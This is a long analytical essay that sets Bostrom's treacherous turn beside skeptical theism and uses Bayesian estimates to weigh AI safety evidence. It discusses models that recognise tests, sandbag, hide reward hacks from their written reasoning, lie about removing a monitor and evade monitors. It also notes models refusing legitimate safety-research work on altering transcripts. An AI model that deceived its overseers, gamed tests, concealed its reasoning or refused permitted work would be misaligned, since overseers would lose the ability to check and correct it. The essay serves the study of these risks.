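In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom responded to critics who thought there was an obvious remedy for dangerous AI. As Danaher describes their proposal, developers would keep a new system in a "box", a closed environment that simulates real situations, and release it only after it had behaved well in many trials. Bostrom argued that a sufficiently intelligent system with bad aims would behave well in order to be released. It would cooperate while people could still stop it and reveal its aims once they couldn't, a change he called the treacherous turn.

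People sometimes hide their intentions until they can act on them. Danaher imagines feigning indifference to a colleague's research until the colleague trusts him with the details, then publishing the ideas as his own. Bostrom thinks an AI could keep up a deception for much longer. It might fail hard tests on purpose to hide how capable it had become. If it suspected that programmers were monitoring its internal workings, it might disguise its planning. It might even welcome being shut down if it calculated that its makers would then build a successor with similar goals. Bostrom allows that there may be a moment when a system has thought of deceiving people but hasn't yet hidden the thought, though he thinks that moment could be brief.

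### Two blocked inferences

In 2015 Danaher pointed out that Bostrom's reply has the same structure as skeptical theism. Skeptical theists deny that we can infer that something is evil from the fact that it looks evil to us, and Bostrom denies the same inference about what looks good. Both appeal to the limits of human understanding and to the long-term plans of a superior mind. Both are also defending a belief they already hold, which for the theist is that God exists and for Bostrom is that superintelligent AI could be catastrophic.

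Danaher lists three differences.

- God has unlimited intelligence and power, while a superintelligent AI would merely have far more than we do.
- Theists usually hold that God created the whole universe, so every part of it is some evidence of his character. An AI did not create the world around it.
- The theist blocks an inference from apparent evil, while Bostrom blocks one from apparent good.

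He thinks the underlying similarity survives all three, but the first matters more than he suggests. Bostrom's AI behaves well at first because people could still switch it off. Nobody could ever switch off an all-powerful creator, so a malicious one would not need to win our trust before harming us. Law's evil god permits some good things only because they make a greater evil possible. Overseers therefore have to consider whether an AI is pretending to be good because it is weak, a possibility theists don't have to consider about God.

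Danaher thinks scepticism about an AI's intentions is easier to justify than scepticism about God's, because the overseers of an AI in a box see only what it does in a few contrived situations. His conclusion is right, but the main problem is the kind of observations available rather than their number. Developers now have records of a great deal of real use as well as tests, but none shows what a system would do if people could no longer stop it, and more records of the same kind would not help.

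### Danaher's two conclusions

Danaher draws two opposed conclusions from the comparison and doesn't choose between them. The first is a *reductio*, an argument that a view should be given up or revised because it leads to absurdity. If an AI could hide its abilities as well as Bostrom imagines, then Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson might already have been doing so in 2015. Danaher calls this absurd partly because it would overturn inferences that engineers rely on every day with good results. It also looks like a local version of Hume's doubt about induction, on which the sun's having risen every day so far doesn't guarantee that it will rise tomorrow. Nobody can refute that doubt, but everyone sensibly ignores it when making plans. If Bostrom's worry is similar, developers should carry on with careful testing. Danaher models this argument on the complaint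 that skeptical theism would leave believers unable to decide whether to rescue a suffering child.

His second conclusion is that we should worry much more than Bostrom does. Scenarios such as the AI that welcomes its own destruction seem outlandish because we are used to thinking about what beings like ourselves could do. If we have no idea how a superintelligence would reason, perhaps we should stop all AI research and hope that no system has already turned against us. AI's benefits wouldn't reassure us, because a system that helps people today could be following a plan that harms them in the long run.

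The *reductio* depends heavily on its examples. Suspecting Watson was absurd because nothing suggested that it could recognise a test or plan a deception, but that isn't true of every later system. The comparison with Hume is also weaker than it looks. His doubt about induction applies equally to sunrises and restaurant kitchens, so it can't explain why an inspector should trust an announced visit less than a surprise one. She should trust it less because the owner wants to pass and knows when to clean. Bostrom's worry is like the inspector's. It also resembles Bergmann's objection to Rowe's sample of goods, except that Bostrom describes an agent with a motive for making the sample unrepresentative.

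The argument for much greater caution errs in the opposite direction, because not knowing how a superintelligence would reason doesn't make treachery probable. If every conceivable scheme deserves equal attention, stopping AI research is no safer than continuing, since an AI's scheme could conceivably be to make us stop. Danaher himself says in a note that a vanishingly small risk of catastrophe need not be taken seriously, but that a risk of 5% or 10% might be enough to act on. Judging whether the risk is near that level requires finding out what actual systems can do.

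### Accepting both blocks

An overseer might accept both arguments, that her system's bad-looking actions may have hidden good reasons and that its good-looking actions may have hidden bad ones. If she concludes that neither kind of action is any evidence of whether the system is aligned, every likelihood ratio is 1. If she began with a probability of 0.9 that the system was aligned, she would still be at 0.9 after a flawless year or a disastrous one. All her confidence would have to come from her prior and from evidence other than conduct, such as what engineers find when they examine the system's internal workings.

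A manager can't consistently accept only one of the arguments in full. If every task ends with the system looking either good or bad, and aligned and misaligned systems each look bad 2% of the time, then each looks good 98% of the time. A manager who dismisses every failure as no evidence therefore can't count successes as evidence of alignment. Danaher cites a similar objection to skeptical theism from Lovering, who argues that every argument for God's existence relies on some claim about what God would do. If we can't make such claims when we discuss evil, we can't make them when we argue for God either.

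It is consistent to give good conduct little weight as evidence for alignment while giving bad conduct much more weight as evidence against it. With the numbers used earlier for Ana, one strange action counted against alignment by about 4.5 to 1, while one uneventful task counted in its favour by only 1.08 to 1. Bostrom's argument needs only this asymmetry. A deceiver may be almost as likely as an aligned system to pass a test, but failing is still strong evidence that something is wrong, as when an inspector finds rats on an announced visit.

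### When good behaviour is still evidence

How much a clean test shows depends on what a misaligned system would probably have done in it. Let *r* be the probability that such a system recognises the test, *k* the probability that it keeps up the pretence if it does, and *m* the probability that it misbehaves when it isn't pretending. It then misbehaves in the test with probability *m*(1 − *rk*). If we assume for simplicity that an aligned system always passes, the likelihood ratio in favour of alignment after a clean test is

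1 / [1 − *m*(1 − *rk*)].

The figures below are illustrative and start from a probability of 0.9 that the system is aligned.

| What a misaligned system is like | *r* | *k* | *m* | Ratio | Probability of alignment after a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recognises the test and never slips | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.900 |
| Usually recognises the test and never slips | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.905 |
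| Always recognises the test but sometimes slips | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.909 |
| Can't recognise the test | 0 | – | 0.5 | 2 | 0.947 |
| Can't recognise the test and has much to gain | 0 | – | 0.9 | 10 | 0.989 |
| Can't recognise the test and has little to gain | 0 | – | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.905 |

An agent that formats spreadsheets for a month without incident has had very little to gain by misbehaving, so its record is hardly any evidence of what it would do with a company's bank passwords. What a system stands to gain by misbehaving now also depends on what it could get by waiting. If it expects its developer to replace it next week, it has less reason to wait than a system that expects to gain more access every month.

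Repeating a test helps less than it seems to. In the second row, 20 clean tests would raise the probability of alignment to 0.96 if the system's chance of recognising each one were independent of the others. But tests from one laboratory tend to resemble each other. If a system that recognises one would recognise them all, the 20 clean results leave the probability at about 0.91.

Redwood Research suggests measuring how well a model notices that it is in a test (*r*) and how well it can conceal its aims from monitors (*k*). If a model is good at both, overseers should expect a clean audit even if it is misaligned. If it is poor at either, a clean audit is stronger evidence of alignment. Anthropic has tried its own auditing methods on models whose character was already known. A human auditor working with an automated one identified all three overt saboteurs and wrongly flagged neither of two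 harmless models. The sample is small, but the result gives Anthropic some reason to treat a clean audit as evidence against overt sabotage. Anthropic can infer little from it about saboteurs that take care to hide.

### How well models recognise tests

Some researchers measure test awareness by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it came from a test or from real use. They report an AUROC, which is roughly the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The highest score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

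Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *EvalDetectBench* with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models, choosing the questions separately for each model because a question that draws out one model's ability may not work on another. Scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families did best. The researchers treat these figures as an upper limit, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. That holds only if models answer honestly, which nobody has checked, and a model following Bostrom's strategy would have good reason to hide its ability to recognise tests.

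The more common method is to have a second model search the first one's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic found that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of some staged scenarios that gave another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, chances to commit blackmail, attempt murder and frame someone for financial crimes. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic said it didn't trust the results to show how it would behave in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

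A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of two successive Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet Opus 4.5 brought it up unprompted 11.0% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 2.3%. An overseer who read only their reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

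Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether this kind of silent recognition could be detected. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a particular symbol in its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, without mentioning that belief in its reasoning. The symbol showed them when the model had recognised a test. They tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, including ten versions of one and 22 of another. None reliably predicted when the symbol would appear, although the model relied on fairly obvious cues.

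### Whether recognition changes what models do

Recognising tests is a problem only if the model behaves differently outside them. Researchers can check this by changing the model's belief about being tested and nothing else. Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5 by adjusting its internal activity to make it less likely to remark on being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this made the model more likely, in some cases, to misbehave when tempted. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, removed signs of test awareness from models' reasoning and found that misbehaviour reliably rose, according to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026).

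A talk titled *Can you just train models not to scheme?* describes training that cut scheming by OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini about 30-fold. The models also became more aware of their situation during the training, so part of the improvement may appear only when a model thinks someone is checking.

Other studies have found smaller effects. Donnelly and colleagues mention work on open models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested changed the answers little, if at all. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely tell tests from real use internally, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

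*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives the clearest recent example of a large effect, using a task on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tended to cheat. Adding a line to the start of the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

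At those rates, one clean run without the added line favours a system that never cheats over one like Fable 5.2 by a likelihood ratio of 1/0.66, or about 1.5 to 1. With the line, the ratio is only 1/0.93, or about 1.08 to 1. A tester who announced every test would need about six clean runs to learn as much as from one unannounced clean run.

Test awareness doesn't always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar real situations. The test measured whether an agent respected warnings it came across during a job. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models remarked on being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs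 and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but what it thought the test was for mattered a great deal. Models that correctly guessed they were supposed to respect warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took a genuine warning for a trick. Performance rose sharply when the researchers told models the correct purpose and fell sharply when they gave an incorrect one. The tests were only approximately matched to real cases, but the experiment shows that a model can misbehave in a test because it is trying to pass.

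The effect also differs between models and between subjects. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) describes a study in which ten models faced everyday dilemmas with a rule to set aside some value, such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might be monitoring their answers. Averaged over 32 values, the increase was about 5 percentage points for one model and 50 for another.

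An overseer therefore needs to know how test awareness changes her own model's behaviour, and in which direction. Anthropic has published part of this for Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares an underlying model with Fable 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and judged that in 43% of audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this made those choices better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a reader can't correct the audit's results without that information. Anthropic accepts that the awareness makes the models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude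 Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### AISI's study of research sabotage

AISI's tests of models working as research assistants, which helped set a prior earlier, are also a good example of how to judge a clean result. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account and covers OpenAI's GPT-5 as well as the three Claude models.

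In each test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and produced the output of every tool the tested model called. It could go back and try a different approach if the tested model refused the task or seemed suspicious. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the model had a user to talk to, and whether the research would change the tested model or another one. A model that wanted to preserve its own values would have had the most to gain when the research would change it.

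An automated grader flagged a few cases as sabotage. People reviewed a sample and judged every case in it a false alarm. In most of them, the model had given a reasonable justification for doing less than its best work. The study therefore found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models.

How much that shows depends on whether the models knew they were being tested. The researchers distinguished two clues that might tell them. The surroundings might look fake, for example because a tool returned an implausible result, or the task might be one that people rarely give an AI outside a test. To check whether the surroundings looked fake, the researchers took ordinary coding jobs that AISI staff had given to Claude, ran them again in the simulation, and asked the Claude models which transcript in each pair came from a test. Most did worse than chance, and the best, the early version of Opus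 4.5, was right only 62% of the time.

In the sabotage scenarios, however, the Claude models could reliably tell the tests from ordinary use, and often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive and high-stakes. Without being asked, the early Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. These figures include passing mentions, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned being tested, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning and didn't ask it to tell tests from real use, so its clean result is harder to interpret than those of the Claude models.

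For the sabotage scenarios, *r* lies somewhere between the rate at which a model mentioned that it might be in a test and the much higher rate at which it could recognise a test when asked. If a misaligned model would sabotage half of these tasks when it thought they were real, and none when it thought they were tests, a clean test has a ratio of 1.7 at an *r* of 0.17. At an *r* of 0.9, the ratio is 1.05. The high stakes gave the scenarios away, so a model that recognised one would probably recognise most of them, and running more would add little.

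The models also refused to help with safety research outside the tests mentioned earlier. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 both refused to help an AISI researcher with a real project that involved altering transcripts so that models under test would report being in real use. This is only an anecdote, but it is the right kind of evidence because it lets us compare a model's behaviour in a test with its behaviour in real work.

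Ivanov argues that a safety test can work even if the model always suspects it is being tested, as long as it can't tell tests from real use. Such a model would have to treat real jobs as possible tests too. Making tests indistinguishable from real use is a sensible goal for ordinary coding, where AISI came close to reaching it. It is much harder in the situations Bostrom had in mind, because a system with a real chance of escaping human control might be able to confirm that the chance was real before it acted.

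### How much of Danaher's charge remains

In 2015, Danaher could fairly complain that Bostrom was asking people to act on a mere possibility. Researchers have since shown that leading models often recognise tests, and that some behave differently when they do. Hume's doubt gives no reason to expect either result. Unlike Hume's doubt, the doubt about AI also depends on how researchers design their experiments, and AISI was able to build a simulation that the models it tested could hardly distinguish from real work.

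These findings support only part of Bostrom's story. A model that cheats less when a prompt mentions a benchmark hasn't shown that it is hiding a long-term plan, and the OpenAI models that did worse in tests did nearly the opposite. A treacherous turn would also require a model to hide its aims for months from people who were looking for them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case partly on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities of this kind. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that they do have such abilities and that test awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that Anthropic found these abilities to be stronger in Mythos 5.2, but still too weak to overturn its argument. Anthropic had already raised its overall estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very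 low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Danaher's charge does apply to the most extreme version of the worry, in which a system recognises every test and never slips. No amount of good behaviour could count against that hypothesis. An overseer can still give it a probability, and that probability limits how confident testing can make her. Suppose she thinks her system is aligned with probability 0.9, misaligned and careless with probability 0.09, and a perfect deceiver with probability 0.01. If a careless system has a one-in-two chance of failing each test, passing ten tests raises the probability of alignment to about 0.989. Passing a thousand more would barely change that figure, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about the perfect deceiver, and only another kind of evidence could reduce it.

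## The agent's own account of its reasons

When an AI's conduct leaves its overseer unsure about it, she can ask why it acted that way. People who suffer often ask God for his reasons too, and William Rowe thought it significant that so many get no answer.

### Rowe's argument from silence

Wykstra compared God to a parent whose infant can't follow the parent's plans. Rowe replied that the comparison makes theism look worse. Loving parents who have to let a child go through a painful treatment stay with her, comfort her, and explain whatever she is old enough to understand. Yet many people suffer terribly without any sense that God is near or any idea what their suffering is for. Rowe therefore counts this silence, as well as the suffering itself, as evidence against God.

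Rowe's argument about God's silence depends only on people who did not feel God's presence when they suffered. Believers who did feel it will deny that he is silent, but their experience doesn't answer the argument. Skeptical theists usually rely on Bergmann's reply that the silence may serve some unknown good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this reply to Bergmann's first two theses.

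This answer is consistent, but it also rules out some evidence for God. A manager who dismisses an AI's failures as no evidence can't count its successes as evidence either. Likewise, if God's silence is no evidence against him, the mere fact that a sufferer seemed to hear from him is no evidence for him, although many believers count such experiences among their best reasons for belief.

The vendor of the port's scheduling system could borrow the skeptical theist's answer and say that the system may have a good reason for not explaining the empty berth, as well as for leaving it empty. Sometimes that would be true. A hospital's scheduling system might postpone an operation because of another patient's test results, which it has to keep confidential. But it could still tell the surgeon that the reason was confidential, and the hospital could name someone with the authority to hear it. The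 harbour master can likewise decide in advance which reasons for silence he will accept. If the system then refuses to answer without giving one of them, its refusal is a second unexplained action. If he assumes a hidden reason for that too, he can never count the system's silence against it.

After one strange action, Ana put the probability that her system had a good reason at about a third. Suppose, for illustration, that when she asks, a system with a good reason gives a plausible explanation 90% of the time and a system without one invents a plausible explanation 60% of the time. If her system gives no plausible explanation, the odds that it had a good reason fall by a factor of four and the probability drops to 0.11. If it gives a plausible explanation, the probability rises only to 0.43, because such explanations are easy to invent.

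Language models seldom refuse to explain their actions. When asked why it deleted a file, a model will usually give a fluent answer, so its overseer more often has to decide whether to believe an explanation than how to interpret silence.

### Could God have a reason to deceive us?

In 2010 the American philosopher Erik Wielenberg argued that skeptical theists can't rely on God's word. *Sceptical theism and a lying God* (Law, 2014) sets out and defends the argument. If our failure to think of a reason for God to permit an evil doesn't show that he has none, neither does our failure to think of a reason for him to lie. So if God's word is our only ground for believing something, we don't know it. Wielenberg's example is the promise that all who believe in Christ will have eternal life.

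God's goodness doesn't guarantee his honesty. Most people think it right to lie to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding, and a perfectly good God would presumably lie if he had an equally strong reason. Since God might often be justified in lying and still hardly ever do it, Law considers only reasons so strong that a good God would be certain to act on them. He argues that if skeptical theism is right, we can't say how likely it is that God has such a reason.

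Bergmann considers a related worry, that God might have a reason to let a demon deceive our senses. He replies that we know about the physical world independently, not by surveying possible goods and concluding that none would justify such a deception. We can then infer that God had no good reason to deceive us about it. Aaron Segal defends trust in God's word along similar lines. Our grounds might be that God has told the truth before, or that lying is generally wrong, and neither involves a noseeum inference. Or we might need no grounds. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought that we are entitled to believe what people tell us until we have a reason to doubt it.

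Law thinks skeptical theism provides the reason for doubt. Suppose Sally tells you something, and you then learn that she had decided to lie if the ball she drew from an urn was black. You have no idea how many of the balls were black. However much you normally trust people, you can no longer rely on what she said. You also can't assume her statement is true and conclude that the ball wasn't black.

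A record of honesty doesn't help you judge the agent's account either. If someone makes ten claims and you confirm seven, you would normally believe the other three. But you shouldn't if, for all you know, he is a confidence trickster who told you seven truths to win your trust. Bostrom's treacherous turn has the same structure, except that the AI wins trust through good behaviour rather than true statements.

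A skeptical theist may object that we accept strangers' word without knowing what reasons they have to lie. But we have long experience of how often strangers lie about ordinary things, and nobody has checked a sample of promises about the afterlife. Law also mentions John Beaudoin's point that if an unknown chance that God is lying doesn't undermine trust in his word, then Rowe can say that an unknown chance of hidden reasons doesn't undermine the noseeum inference. Skeptical theists who think nobody can assign these probabilities seem to have no good answer. Those who give rough estimates can say that hidden reasons for permitting evil are common and hidden reasons for lying are rare, but they would have to explain why.

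### Deception and an opaque mind

In *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, Wielenberg (2025) gives up part of his earlier argument. He says he was mistaken to think that skeptical theism supports a real chance that God deceives us for some great unknown good. Bergmann's theses are too modest to have that result. He now relies instead on the amount of evil that nobody can explain and on a record of deception.

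If the fawn's suffering were the only evil we couldn't explain, Wielenberg says, we could reasonably assume that God had a good reason for it, as he did for all the others. But the world contains a vast number of evils we can't explain. Assuming that God exists, Wielenberg thinks the best explanation is "opaque theism", the view that God's mind is so far beyond ours that we generally have little understanding of why he does what he does. It would be odd if we failed to understand only his reasons for permitting evil, so we should expect not to understand his reasons for speaking either.

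Wielenberg takes his examples of divine deception from Christian scripture. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus describes the end of the age and tells his disciples that "this generation" will not pass away before it comes. Early Christians expected to live to see it but didn't. Wielenberg thinks Jesus deceived his disciples about the future in this case. He also counts the Incarnation as deception, because many people reasonably took Jesus for an ordinary man.

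The argument depends on two claims, that God has deceived people and that we don't understand his reasons. If God had deceived people but we understood why, we could judge whether the same motive applied to a new promise. If his reasons were obscure but he had never deceived anyone, we could perhaps rely on his record. But if his reasons are obscure and his record is mixed, we can't tell whether the promise of eternal life is like Jesus's correct prediction that Peter would deny him, or like his prediction about the end of the age.

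This is also Wielenberg's answer to those who would trust testimony until they have a reason for doubt. He accepts their principle but says that we have such a reason. He adapts an example from Tess Dewhurst, who points out that a customer in a café may assume that the waiter hasn't poisoned her coffee. In Wielenberg's version, the waiter has already poisoned and deceived other customers for reasons she can't understand, so she can no longer make that assumption or take his word for things.

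The weakest part of the argument is the record of predictions it relies on. Some Christians believe that the events Jesus predicted have already happened, while others believe that they are still to come and that he never meant to date them. Wielenberg thinks both readings strain the text. Non-Christians can say that Jesus was wrong, which would make the prediction a mistake rather than a deception. The argument also applies only to what God says about the future.

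An AI's overseer can find a record of its false statements without interpreting scripture. The OpenAI agent that removed its monitor told the programmer that it hadn't. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work. Wielenberg's point about understanding the motive is useful here. If an engineer finds that nearly all of an agent's false reports follow a failed test, she can distrust its reports of success and still believe it about where it saved a file. To find such a pattern, she has to know something about what drives the agent, and one obvious place to look is the text it writes before it acts.

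### Whether written reasoning shows what drives a model

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this reasoning can influence the result. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what drove the result.

In April 2025 Anthropic published a test of how faithfully two models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, report their reasoning. The researchers slipped hints about the answers into exam questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. According to Techzine's *Transparency in AI reasoning process falls short*, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was often longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it for brevity.

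In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers suggested by hints. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but their reasoning mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time. One model, given a hint at a wrong medical answer, wrote an elaborate justification for it without mentioning the hint. Training on harder mathematics and programming problems made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

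An overseer learns very little when such reasoning contains no confession. If a model mentions 25% of the hints it uses, reasoning that mentions no hint is only 1.33 times (1/0.75) as likely when the model used no hint as when it used one. If the model mentions 2%, the ratio falls to about 1.02. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports the researchers' own conclusion that reading the reasoning can flag bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

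Testing whether an explanation mentions the hint may be too strict, however. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. Similarly, a student might work towards an answer she had glimpsed in the back of the book, and every step she wrote down could still matter to how she got there. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test were rated as faithful by other measures. But an overseer who wants to know whether a model disclosed its use of a hint needs the stricter test.

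There is also direct evidence that written reasoning affects what models do. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment on 396 pairs of decisions that had ended in different actions. Researchers gave a model the prompt from one decision in each pair and part of the reasoning from the other. When they included about 90% of the borrowed reasoning, the model's preferred action matched that reasoning 68.9% of the time. In control pairs, where both decisions had ended in the same action, the figure was 98.5%. With only the first 10% of the borrowed text, the model still leaned towards the action that the text had originally led to.

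How much a model's written reasoning affects its answer depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the task right. On other tasks, a model may settle on its answer early and keep writing long afterwards. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) studies the same difference by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether they affect what follows. It concludes that task difficulty influences whether the reasoning has any effect.

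This may seem to conflict with Anthropic's test, in which models became less honest about hints as the questions got harder. The likely explanation is that harder questions made the hint more useful, but the model could still use it without writing anything because the hint supplied the answer.

Models also give wrong reasons when nobody has planted a hint and nothing is at stake. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations by changing details of the prompt and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Some of the reasoning named the wrong cause, and some left out an important one. One model's explanation for choosing the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* was that the show had been a big hit. The paper also cites earlier work in which models answered yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with reasoning to support each answer. A model has no obvious reason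 to deceive anyone about a cartoon, and people often misjudge their own motives too, so a false explanation on its own is weak evidence of bad aims.

Other omissions are more worrying. In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. Infobae's *Una IA que aprendió a hacer trampa* (2026) describes a test in which an early version of Claude was told not to use a certain programming shortcut. The model used it anyway and added a label to the code falsely stating that it hadn't. The tool picked up explicit planning to deceive the grader, but none of this appeared in the visible answer. In another test the researchers rigged a calculator to return a wrong result. The model had already worked out the right answer internally, so it gave that and didn't mention the discrepancy. A user would be glad to get the correct answer, but would also want to know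 that the calculator was broken.

### The Gemini 4 Argon training run

A developer who finds a model discussing reward hacks in its reasoning may be tempted to penalise the model for writing about them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty meant to discourage reward hacks was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

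The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common. Anyone judging by the reasoning alone would have thought that the penalty was working, but the model was probably taking more shortcuts while writing about them less.

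In this kind of training, a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a high score. A solution that uses a shortcut gets the full reward if it doesn't mention the shortcut, but is penalised if it does. Training therefore favours leaving the shortcut unmentioned, even if the model never plans to deceive anyone.

Google also had a comparable run made after it hid the reasoning from view, so the penalty could no longer act on it directly. In that run, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from a small run that was not part of any model Google released.

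Suppose that 10% of solutions are reward hacks and that honest solutions never mention hacking. At the start of training, reasoning that didn't mention hacking favoured an honest solution by a likelihood ratio of 1/0.112, or about 9 to 1, which left a 1.2% chance of a hack. By the end, the ratio was 1/0.364, or about 2.7 to 1, and the chance of a hack was 3.9%. The reasoning was still useful, since the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, but the absence of any mention had become much weaker evidence of an honest solution.

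OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) had reported a similar result. Models planning to cheat on coding tasks often wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Penalising such thoughts didn't stop most of the cheating but made the models hide their intent. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong pressure on written reasoning, and Google cites its own accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes there. A company that trains its models to write only reassuring things will get reassuring text even from models that intend to cheat.

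Avoiding direct penalties may not be enough. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi thinks indirect pressure may be partly why reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. For example, a developer might reward a model for polished final answers and find that its reasoning has changed too.

### How well models can control what they write

A model must be able to control its reasoning to fake it. In March 2026 most models could barely control theirs. Researchers from OpenAI and several universities gave more than 13 leading models instructions about their reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports success rates from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most below 10%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was told to avoid "XOR" but used it, noted the slip in its reasoning, and used it four more times.

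That evidence is already out of date. On a similar measure, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Thinking controlled its reasoning 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. When researchers told Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning and just used its tools. These results don't show that Astra usually hides its reasons, and it did better than Sol on several broader safety tests. But an overseer of Astra can no longer assume, as she might have a few months earlier, that a model can't control what its written reasoning reveals.

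Reading an AI's reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching violations. In a simulated security test, Britain's AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations in GPT-6 Astra's records. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it was given only the actions, and 51% when it was also given the full reasoning. Assuming no false alarms, an innocent record was about 5 times as likely to get an all-clear as one with a violation when the monitor had only the actions, but only about twice as likely when it also had the reasoning.

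OpenAI hasn't explained the drop or said how many records the test included. The other model's justifications may have swayed the monitor, or the two models may have had the same blind spots, since both came from the same company. In other experiments, monitors that read the reasoning caught problems they missed when they saw only the actions. An overseer should therefore test whether the reasoning improves her monitor's judgement before she relies on it.

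### When an explanation is evidence

Ana's system gave a plausible explanation, which raised the probability that it had a good reason from 0.33 to 0.43. Suppose she can check the explanation, and that a true one always passes but a false one passes only one time in 20. A system without a good reason would then give a plausible explanation that passes only 3% of the time (60% × 5%), compared with 90% for a system with one. If the explanation passes, this 30 to 1 ratio raises her probability from the original 0.33 to 0.94. Most of that increase comes from the check, which Ana can carry out without trusting the system.

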